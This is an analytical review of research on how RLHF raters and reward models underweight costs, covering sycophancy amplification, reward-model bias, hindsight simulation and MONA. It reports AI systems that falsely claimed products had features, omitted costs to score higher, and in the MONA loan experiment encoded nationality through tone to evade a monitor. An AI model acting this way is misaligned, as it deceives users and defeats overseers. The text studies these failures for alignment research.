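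This correction also requires knowing the cost of each new plan, since a plan with smaller benefits and costs could get the same score of 7.6. It relies on the 30% staying constant, too. Shah and colleagues call their similar assumption a strong one, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. The weight can also change with the size of a cost, as it did in the sales tax experiment.

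### How training enlarges a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces a bias from the raters' choices to the trained AI. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its mathematics applies to any property that a response either has or lacks, such as proposing an expensive plan. Training makes a property more common if responses that have it are overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses the AI would give before training. When training is light, the property becomes more common if responses that have it score higher on average than responses that lack it.

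The average score for a kind of plan depends on how strongly raters prefer it, as well as on how often they do. Suppose an AI proposes either a cheap plan or one of ten expensive plans, with each expensive plan equally likely. Raters prefer each of nine expensive plans to the cheap one 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which could bankrupt the clinic, only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the nine scores 0.41 above the cheap plan and the tenth scores 4.6 below it. The expensive plans therefore score slightly lower on average than the cheap one, even though raters usually prefer nine of the ten.

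Very light training would make the AI propose expensive plans slightly less often. Heavier training would make it propose them more often, because it almost eliminates the tenth plan and multiplies the odds of the other nine. At β = 0.25, the AI would propose an expensive plan 82% of the time. So a check of average scores, or of a lightly trained model, could miss a bias towards expensive plans that appears with heavier training.

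To see how common such score gaps are for sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the AI's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The responses that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had an AI write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. A similar test for costs would need plans whose real costs and benefits are known, which takes much more work than looking up a fact.

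Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief that an answer agrees with. The opposite seems likely for implementation costs, because a user who has to carry out a plan has more reason to care about the work involved. If both guesses are right, replacing users with paid annotators would reduce sycophancy but lead raters to underweight implementation costs more.

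Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree, but this can't detect an error that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about errors that arise from shared working conditions. The point applies equally when every rater reads the same incomplete plan. Two raters who see only the app's licence fee would agree 91% of the time, the same rate as two raters who know every cost and count it in full, but the second pair would usually choose the other plan.

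### Features that reward models like more than people do

A reward model can also exaggerate a weak tendency in its training examples. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features of AI-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. These features occur together in ordinary answers, and a longer answer may also contain more information. The researchers therefore made counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature.

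They first had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of a feature such as jargon, for example by replacing "healthy blood pressure" with a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had it rewrite the result without the extra jargon, and compared the two rewritten versions. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a difference in score. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers used the majority's choice.

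On average, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. People therefore slightly disliked features that the reward model rewarded. Disagreement among the judges wouldn't explain the opposite sign, though it could have weakened the human correlation.

The averages combine features with very different results. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

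In the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair had jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference for jargon from this slight one.

None of the five features is a cost, so the study shows how a bias can grow, but not that reward models neglect costs. A similar bias could arise for expensive plans, though. They may tend to be more detailed or ambitious, and a reward model could learn to give higher scores to expensive plans because expense often accompanies qualities that raters like. Vagueness is the feature closest to a hidden cost, since a plan that only says "move to the new system" leaves out the work involved. But the vagueness pairs were answers to research questions, so it isn't certain that reward models also give higher scores to vague plans.

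To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. Training on these new examples reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, with almost no change on a general test of quality. Disagreement fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

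A developer could make similar examples for costs by taking a rejected plan and adding six weeks of staff training with no extra benefit. These examples would teach a reward model to penalize costs, but not by how much. A reward model with *w* = 0.3 already ranks the lower-cost of two otherwise identical plans first. Further training on such pairs would keep widening the difference in scores, because none of them includes a benefit that justifies a higher cost. To learn the right weight, it also needs pairs in which the higher-cost plan brings a larger benefit, with correct labels for which plan is better overall.

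### A test that includes wasted work

The benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a preference for needless cost. It tests whether reward models and general language models can recognise the better of two records of an AI agent's work. Its 1,171 pairs cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing harmful requests, and tasks where the available tools are irrelevant or missing. Some of the worse records show agents that repeat a tool call unnecessarily, make mistakes about a budget, or retry a failed step without changing anything.

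The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70.0% of the time on average, and the best conventional reward model 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. When tools were irrelevant, the judges often chose an agent that made pointless tool calls over one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this an "effort bias" and suggest that the judges have learned to treat more tool use as more helpful. The reward models in Planorama similarly gave higher scores to trivia plans with more steps, although users preferred fewer.

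An unnecessary tool call takes time and often money, so effort bias is a small example of rewarding the use of time and money for its own sake. But the judges may have seen the calls as a sign of careful checking, in which case they overestimated the benefit. The benchmark gives no figure for how often they made this mistake. A panel of language models chose the correct answers, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with one another. The judges read records of finished work, whereas someone rating a plan has to imagine the calls. The benchmark doesn't measure how much money or upkeep a plan would require from an organisation.

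### What a penalty on costs could do

If a reward model undervalues costs, a developer could subtract a penalty for them from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this kind of penalty can go wrong. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to score highly with a reward model. In some runs, they subtracted points for every token (a word or part of a word) to discourage long answers.

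| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less often right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

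Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where correcting one bias leads the AI to exploit another feature that the reward model overvalues. This probably happened here because expressions of doubt take up space and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The drop in accuracy may have other causes too, since a model trained to be brief might leave out steps that help it find the answer. The result comes from one small model and one reward model, though it held across repeated runs.

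The easiest way to exploit a penalty on costs would be to leave costs out of the plan. For a reward model with *w* = 0.3, a penalty of 70% of a plan's stated costs is exactly the right amount if the plan states all its costs.

| Plan | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Booking app, all costs stated | 7.6 | 2 |
| Booking app, only the licence fee stated | 9.4 | 8 |
| Text reminders | 6.4 | 5 |

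When descriptions are honest, the penalty works as intended and the reminders rank first. But the AI can score higher by proposing the app and mentioning only the licence fee. Leaving out the other costs gains it 6 points with the penalty, up from 1.8 without it. A rater who learns to count costs in full creates the same incentive to omit them, so correcting underweighting makes it more important to find hidden costs. If the penalty depended on the app's real cost of 8, the incomplete description would score 3.8 and the reminders would rank first, but someone would have to know the real cost.

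A smaller penalty could at least prevent training from making the bias worse. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops an unwanted property from becoming more common. For the clinic, with all costs stated, that penalty takes 1.2 points off the app's score. The AI would then propose each plan half the time, as it did before training, even though the reminders are clearly better. Giving both plans their true scores would require taking 5.6 points off the app and 1.4 off the reminders.

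Before training, a developer would probably test the penalty on existing plans. If those plans describe their costs honestly, the penalty would pass, and the problem would appear only once the AI started writing plans to suit the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that tests on a fixed set of responses can give identical results for a correction that works, one that shifts the bias elsewhere and one that overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true value of every response.

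They also found practical examples. One published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of test answers. When they used corrected reward models to choose the best of several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without creating or enlarging another.

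They recommend testing a correction on the responses an AI produces under the new reward, starting from at least two different models, and measuring other features besides the one it targets. To test a cost penalty, a developer would collect the plans the AI writes after training and have someone work out what they would really cost. The developer could then check whether the AI had started to omit costs, shift work onto people whose time the penalty doesn't count, or avoid ambitious plans that were worth the expense.

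## Showing raters the consequences before they rate

Someone who rates a plan after seeing its results no longer has to guess what the description left out. But waiting for real results could add a year to every rating, and testing bad advice on real people could harm them. Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues therefore proposed showing raters simulated results, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in *RLHS*, a 2025 paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. People made better purchases with a shopping assistant trained this way than with one trained on immediate ratings. But the gain seems to have come mainly from truthful statements about what the products could do, and the experiments give little evidence on whether raters underweight costs.

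### How hindsight simulation works

In an online shop, the method has four steps:

1. An AI assistant advises a customer who needs a product with a particular feature. Another language model plays the customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model, which can be the assistant's own, simulates the outcome, such as whether the product turns out to have the feature.
4. The customer, who now knows the outcome, rates the assistant or says which of two assistants was better.

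Training then uses these ratings in the same way as ordinary RLHF, which leaves out the third step. Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two quantities:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the benefit minus the cost at time *t*, *k* is the time of the rating, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later results less weight. Foresight value adds up the results over the next *N* steps under the rater's predictions, *P*. Hindsight value adds up the results that have already happened, which depend on 𝒯, how the world actually responds to the person's actions.

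An adviser can change *P* but not 𝒯. Suppose an AI tells the clinic's manager that transferring the patient records to the booking app will take an afternoon. If the manager believes this, the app's foresight value goes up, but its hindsight value stays the same because the transfer still takes weeks. An AI trained on foresight ratings can raise its score by making people optimistic, while one trained on hindsight ratings has to lead them to choices that turn out better.

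This only works if the advice affects the simulated outcome solely through the manager's choice of plan. Once the manager has picked the app, the simulated year should go the same way whatever the AI said about it. If the simulator used the AI's estimate from the conversation, it would simulate a transfer lasting one afternoon and repeat the original error.

This rule is easy to follow for a television, because the product data list its features. It is harder to follow for a plan, because the simulator has to get the clinic's actions from the plan itself. It would need to use the plan's steps and ignore its descriptions of how easy they are.

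### Buying a television from a chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop and in similar settings for restaurants and online courses. In the shop, each customer needed one feature and otherwise wanted the lowest price. The assistant knew the prices and descriptions of three products, though a description might not mention a feature. Some customers could see the prices, and others had to ask.

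The measure of a customer's true utility takes account of both the required feature and the price. In one published conversation, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its description didn't give the resolution. To see how the price matters, suppose that an 8K television is worth $2,000 to this customer and any other television is worth nothing. If B lacks 8K, buying C leaves the customer $562 better off, buying A leaves them $140 better off, and buying B leaves them $1,010 worse off. (The study's utility scores use a much smaller scale.)

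This customer couldn't see the prices. The assistant trained on immediate ratings reported all three correctly but claimed that B had 8K resolution, so the customer bought B. The assistant trained with hindsight named A and C as suitable and recommended C because it was cheaper.

Showing the prices didn't prevent the same kind of false claim. Another customer, who could see them, needed a television that played 3D films. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said all three televisions did, although the description of the cheapest, at $953, didn't say so. The assistant trained with hindsight pointed this out and recommended a suitable television at $1,475.

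In both conversations, the customer paid close attention to price, so a false claim about the cheapest television led them to buy it. They overestimated what a cheap product would do for them, which is a different mistake from neglecting the cost of an expensive one.

A third conversation does involve a hidden cost, and here the hindsight method failed. The customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Two dishwashers had such racks, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it, paying $180 more than necessary.

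This omission couldn't lower the rating, because the customer found out only about the dishwasher they had bought. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight and acknowledge that it may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. They also tried oracle hindsight, which also reveals the facts about products the customer didn't buy. For the clinic, that would mean simulating a year of text reminders as well as a year of the booking app, even if the AI had never suggested reminders.

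The published conversations show what can happen when prices are visible or hidden, but Liang and colleagues don't report separate results for the two conditions, so we can't tell how often these outcomes occur.

They found little difference overall between partial and oracle hindsight. They conclude that the underlying problem is people's wrong predictions rather than the limits on what people can observe, which the theory of partly informed raters addresses. But these customers predicted wrongly because the assistant misdescribed features they couldn't check. So hidden information explains the result at least as well as poor forecasting does.

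### What simulated and real customers thought

In the simulated shop, assistants trained on immediate ratings pleased their customers but left them worse off. The table gives averages for Llama-2-7b, a small language model, trained with the usual algorithm for the last step of RLHF. The maximum satisfaction score is 1.

| Training | Customers' satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
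| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The large simulator was Llama-3.1-70B, and the small one was the assistant's own model. Immediate ratings did less damage, with a utility of −0.51, under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

For the human study, Liang and colleagues used two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8b, both trained with DPO. They recruited 200 people online and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and saw answers the assistant had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether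 the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

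People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so collecting more of those ratings wouldn't have revealed which was better. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction had no detectable relation to how well they had done.

The later difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the assistant trained with hindsight did better consistently across the ten scenarios. But the published p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the ratings after the outcome, overstate the evidence. They are calculated as if participants were independent, but people in the same scenario with the same assistant read the same prepared answers, so there were effectively only ten scenarios to compare.

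The study provides much less evidence about costs. Participants learned whether the product had the required feature, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 measures their disappointment about a missing benefit. The products were invented, and participants had no installation or upkeep to do. Other tests also suggest that the training mainly improved honesty. On TrustLLM, a benchmark unrelated to shopping, the average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

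The ratings used in training didn't come from human annotators either. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the simulator, so even the assistant labelled "RLHF" had learned from an AI's preferences. The human study therefore tests the trained assistants, not the quality of human annotators' labels. It does show that people change their ratings when they learn a true outcome, which is encouraging. But an annotator who reads a simulated outcome for a stranger may react less strongly than a shopper who has just made a bad choice.

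To check the AI rater, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two shops' assistants in each of ten training scenarios. The AI's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a perfect score would still occur about 3% of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 70%. Comparing the AI with the majority also hides how much individuals disagreed.

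### What a simulation might leave out

The simulation may omit the same costs that the rater misses. A simulator with no data on how clinics transfer records may simulate a year in which the app works from the first day. If the simulation shows only the licence fee, raters will choose the app as often as they would after reading an incomplete description.

Liang and colleagues reply that an imperfect simulator is still useful because it removes the incentive to influence raters' predictions. The small simulator's result of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large one, supports this. However, a shop is an easy test, since the simulator has to work out little more than whether a product has one feature. Random mistakes about this partly cancel out over many ratings. If a simulator always leaves out staff time, its mistakes don't cancel out, and training would favour plans that use a lot of staff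 time.

Simulating people is difficult too. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a paper on training models to imitate people, cites a study whose title calls AI-simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users in agentic evaluations". In Planorama, an AI agent's own attempts predicted better than reward models which trivia plans helped people, but those tasks took at most three minutes. Mistakes accumulate over longer chains of events. A simulator that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, gets all of ten steps right only 35% of the time. Liang and colleagues list such multi-stage processes as a limitation and suggest simulations that adapt as the situation develops.

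How long the simulation lasts matters as well. They prove that the error from stopping after *N* steps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the best and worst possible results in one step. This limit shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but the rate depends on γ. If a clinic discounts the future by 5% a year, each additional simulated year reduces the limit by only 5%, and halving it takes about 14 years. The formula describes the worst case, and a much shorter simulation is enough if most of the benefits and costs arrive early.

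Stopping the simulation too soon can favour either kind of plan. Suppose the app costs $5,000 to buy and install and $3,000 to run for the year. If its benefits and running costs are spread evenly, a simulation of the first month shows the clinic losing about $4,400, although the app makes $2,000 over the whole year, so a rater would be too harsh on it. A rater would be too lenient on the duplicated phone-number function in the clinic's software, because the reminders fail only after a year and eleven months of simulated use would show nothing wrong.

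Even a perfect simulation may not correct underweighting. The definition of hindsight value assumes that people can accurately assess everything they have received so far, but the developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI had saved them. A simulation can avoid that problem by reporting the hours, so the rater doesn't have to estimate them. But a rater who reads the full cost and still counts only 30% of it will choose the app as often as before. Seeing the cost may help a rater who had neglected it because it was distant or abstract, but it is less likely to help one who cares little about other people's money.

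Similarly, a simulation can include the receptionist's evenings, but someone has to decide that they matter. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that any method that aims at long-term results must state whose welfare counts, over what period, by which values, and how it distributes benefits and harms. Using a simulated rating from the clinic's manager settles whose welfare counts without anyone having discussed it.

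### The case for judging plans in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes almost the opposite of hindsight simulation. Advanced AI systems would learn from an overseer's foresight, because an AI that learns from outcomes may find strategies that produce good results on paper but that no overseer understands.

Their concern is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. It is especially hard to detect when one step prepares the ground for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation because it chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the expected later rewards. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, removes the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's opinion:

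$$\text{Ordinary: } \max\; r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max\; r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

In MONA, *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for step *i*, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

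One experiment used simulated loan applications. An AI based on Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the AI learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone when making its decision. The monitor, which looked for any mention of nationality, gave almost no penalties. With MONA, the AI didn't learn to do this, because the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision. It scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

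Farquhar and colleagues then made the overseer's approval depend on an outcome. A second model, kept fixed during training, made the loan decision, and the result became the reward for the rewriting step. The AI again learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight feedback and name Liang's method specifically. They expect foresight feedback to be safer for future superhuman systems, with other methods used to handle errors such as flattery.

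A clinic could face a simpler version of the problem. An AI might propose cancelling every appointment that the patient hasn't confirmed by the previous evening. Missed appointments would fall sharply because cancelled ones don't count as missed. A rater who saw only the simulated year's attendance figures might approve the plan, but would probably have asked what happens to the patients if they had read it first.

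For implementation costs, though, relying on foresight keeps the error that hindsight was meant to correct. An overseer with *w* = 0.3 will approve of the booking app, and MONA will train the AI to propose it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Proposing a plan without mentioning its costs is another example. They also found, in a small grid world, that an AI could learn well from an overseer whose estimates contained a lot of random noise. But underweighting isn't random, because it consistently favours plans with high implementation costs.

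MONA may also make the AI perform worse, because an overseer will reject some unusual strategies that would have worked. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems in use when they wrote the paper, and their experiments involved short tasks designed to reward cheating. The loan result shows that rewarding outcomes can bring back hidden strategies, but not how often this would happen with ordinary advice.

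They rank ways of producing the overseer's approval by how safe they expect each to be. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves. In a slightly less safe version, they predict how useful the action will be if the AI continues, and in the next, a research team or a prediction market makes that prediction. Simulating outcomes ranks below these, and rewarding real outcomes ranks last. Hindsight simulation is closest to having the overseer complete the task in a simulator, which prevents any reward hack that the overseer would be very unlikely to carry out, but not one that the overseer might carry out without noticing.

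The ranking suggests a compromise for costs. A research team could look up what other clinics spent on transferring their records and give the overseer that figure before the overseer judges the plan. The overseer would then have a much better estimate of the cost. The approval would still be a forecast, so the AI would gain nothing from manipulating the outcome of its own plan. This would address hidden costs and low estimates but not underweighting, and it would require a great deal of research for each kind of plan.

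### Learning from real outcomes

Some later work replaces simulated outcomes with real ones. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single rating can mislead when an answer's consequences come later or when judging it requires information that appears only after someone has acted on it. It proposes asking people again over time and combining their later reflections with data on what they did. The behavioural data would help measure costs, since people's memories of their own effort are unreliable. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' long-term well-being, describes a practical obstacle. Companies rarely measure long-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into frequent training signals, while pricing and retention goals reward quick, pleasant conversations.

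For AI agents that act on computers, real outcomes are much easier to collect, because the computer responds within seconds. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), an agent takes an action and records what happened. A "hindsight teacher" with access to both the task and the result then reassesses the action word by word. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's. The agent must choose later actions without access to their results, so it can benefit from this training only if it has learned to anticipate them.

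*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) has a similar aim. A teacher reviews a finished attempt and writes down lessons, and training teaches the agent to produce them as warnings before it acts. The researchers checked 5,216 records of this process to see how often the lessons concerned details such as tool names, the required answer format or the turn limit. Getting these wrong is an implementation cost for an agent, since a wrong tool name wastes a step. However, neither method uses human raters, and learning to avoid failed commands may not teach an agent to value a receptionist's time.

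*ReLiveGym* (2026) comes closer to capturing delayed costs by having agents work through several weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, one version of the agent receives a record of its earlier commitments, how they turned out, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. Another approach starts three agents at once and, to stay within budget, eliminates the worst performers on days 2 and 7. An agent whose choices look good in the first week but cause trouble in the third would survive both cuts.

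## Asking about costs directly

Asking about costs before anyone carries out a plan is simpler than simulating its consequences. Researchers have graded plans against written criteria that include cost, made people question a plan before accepting it, and trained models on finished research to predict which proposals will work. No study has yet shown that any of these methods makes raters weigh costs better. In the study that rewarded an AI for avoiding wasted effort, the AI's plans became more complicated.

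### Grading research plans against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an output. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics instead of experiments or human ratings to train an AI to write research plans.

The criteria came from published papers. For each paper, a language model (Llama 4 Maverick) picked out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it described the problem the researchers had faced, summarised their solution, and listed 15 things a good plan would need. Claude 4 Sonnet cut each list to ten and kept the best problem from each paper. This produced 6,872 machine learning problems for training and 685 for testing. One test problem was to improve the instructions that language models read when using software tools, and one of its criteria was that the plan should specify when to stop revising them.

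The researchers then trained Qwen-3-30B, an open-weight model, to write plans for these problems, with an unchanged copy of the same model as the grader. Only the grader saw the criteria and the summarised solution. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which covered completeness, detail, flaws, justification, cost and effort, ethics, and consistency. A criterion counted as met only if that part of the plan violated none of them:

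$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}} - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty was 1 for a plan that exceeded 750 words or ignored the required format, and 0 otherwise.

The cost guideline required the grader to check whether something that needed less human effort or fewer resources would work equally well. It covers only waste, and a plan that met three of its ten criteria wastefully would lose 0.3. The clinic's booking app would pass, because text reminders prevent fewer missed appointments and so don't work equally well. But the app is still the worse plan, because its extra benefit is smaller than its extra cost.

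### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 new problems. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Scientifically sound | 72.5% |
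| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible | 36.4% |

The experts noticed that the trained model's plans involved more unnecessary work, yet still found them more useful. They may have underweighted the extra work, or they may have sensibly accepted a few wasted steps because they expected these plans to give better results. Nobody carried out the plans, so we can't tell which. Si's reviewers had expected too much from AI research ideas, so the better results these experts expected may not have appeared.

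The experts' instructions mention cost several times. They define the more feasible plan as the one with fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, but allow difficult steps if the plan justifies them and simpler alternatives are worse. They say an ideal plan uses both money and researchers' effort efficiently, and give training a new language model from scratch when adapting an existing one would be enough as an example of inefficiency. "Extremely costly steps" also count against a plan when experts judge whether it meets the requirements. In a separate part of the task, experts had to mark a criterion as failed if the plan met it inefficiently.

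However, the experts never had to estimate how many hours, how much money, or what upkeep a plan would need, or who would do the work. The question about overall usefulness mentioned an average graduate student who would carry out the plan, but it concerned how much the plan would help that student, not how much work it would create. The strict rule about inefficiency may also have had little effect. Goel and colleagues describe the experts as lenient, usually accepting a criterion if the plan addressed it at all.

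### Why the cost guideline didn't work

As training went on, the grader scored the plans higher on cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which Goel and colleagues used as an independent check, scored them lower on the same guideline. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to overrate them. They used the version from step 100, before the two graders' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120, but even that version lost on feasibility when human experts judged the plans.

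They conclude that Qwen-3-30B is poor at judging cost efficiency. Stronger models may find it difficult too. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 graded the same plans, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a plan covered everything a criterion required, kappa was between 0.57 and 0.63. On cost and effort, it was only 0.17 to 0.25. (Kappa tends to be low when most plans pass, so this may exaggerate the difficulty.)

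The other guidelines may have worked against the one on cost. In an experiment with a smaller model, one version learned from the specific criteria alone and another from the criteria plus all seven guidelines. AI judges considered the second version's plans more feasible in only 28.6% of comparisons, although only its reward included a check on cost. Guidelines that reward detail and justification encourage a model to add things, which may have outweighed the single guideline that discouraged it. The second version also trained for twice as many steps, which could explain some of the difference.

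A grader trained on pairs of plans with known implementation costs might help. Reward models for code became much better at recognising maintainable programs once their training examples covered maintainability. However, pairs of plans with known costs are much harder to collect.

### Making people question a plan

Asking people to examine a plan's steps might reveal costs that a list of criteria misses. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including their errors.

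Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers assigned them to four groups:

- The "assumptions" group chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted.
- The "what if" group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question.
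- The control group just clicked a button to continue.

The main outcome was overreliance, defined as accepting a flawed plan or draft. The researchers also recorded whether people changed their readiness rating, whether their feedback correctly identified an error or the lack of one, and how demanding they found the work.

People in the assumptions group changed their ratings more often than those in the control group. They also overrelied less and gave more accurate feedback than the "what if" group. But neither overreliance nor accuracy differed clearly between the assumptions and control groups, so the simple comparisons don't show that asking about assumptions was better than asking nothing.

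A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks appears to reverse the result, with accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group. But the model also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome is coded backwards, so that it predicts mistakes instead of correct answers. Accuracy would then be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group, a substantial benefit from the questions. The published test results conflict on whether this difference could be due to chance, with one giving p = 0.002 and another p = 0.33.

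The assumptions questions added little effort. Overall mental workload didn't differ clearly between the four groups, and people found the assumptions questions less demanding than the two kinds combined. They rated the combination as the most helpful, although it didn't clearly improve their judgments. One of 12 people interviewed separately said the "what if" question was "more mental work than I expected". Both kinds of question led people to look at steps they had skipped and return to the source material.

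None of the questions were about cost, although the irrelevant steps in one plan would have wasted time. In the clinic example, a question about assumptions might lead a rater to notice that the booking app plan assumes the new system can read the old patient records. Noticing this could reveal a hidden cost or raise a low estimate, but it would do less to correct underweighting.

### Predicting results from finished research

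Raters can also overestimate a plan's benefit, and a model that has learned from past projects might correct them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. Each pair came with a research goal, descriptions of both methods with the results removed, and a label for the method that won on most benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers.

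The researchers tested the trained system on 1,585 pairs of methods, at least one of which was newer than GPT-4.1's training data. The system chose the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for the untrained model with the same search tool. A choice counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the descriptions.

For comparison, 25 experts judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language research. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of pairs and the system was right for 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs that could be due to chance. Choosing the best expert in each area after seeing the results raises the human figure to 60.0%.

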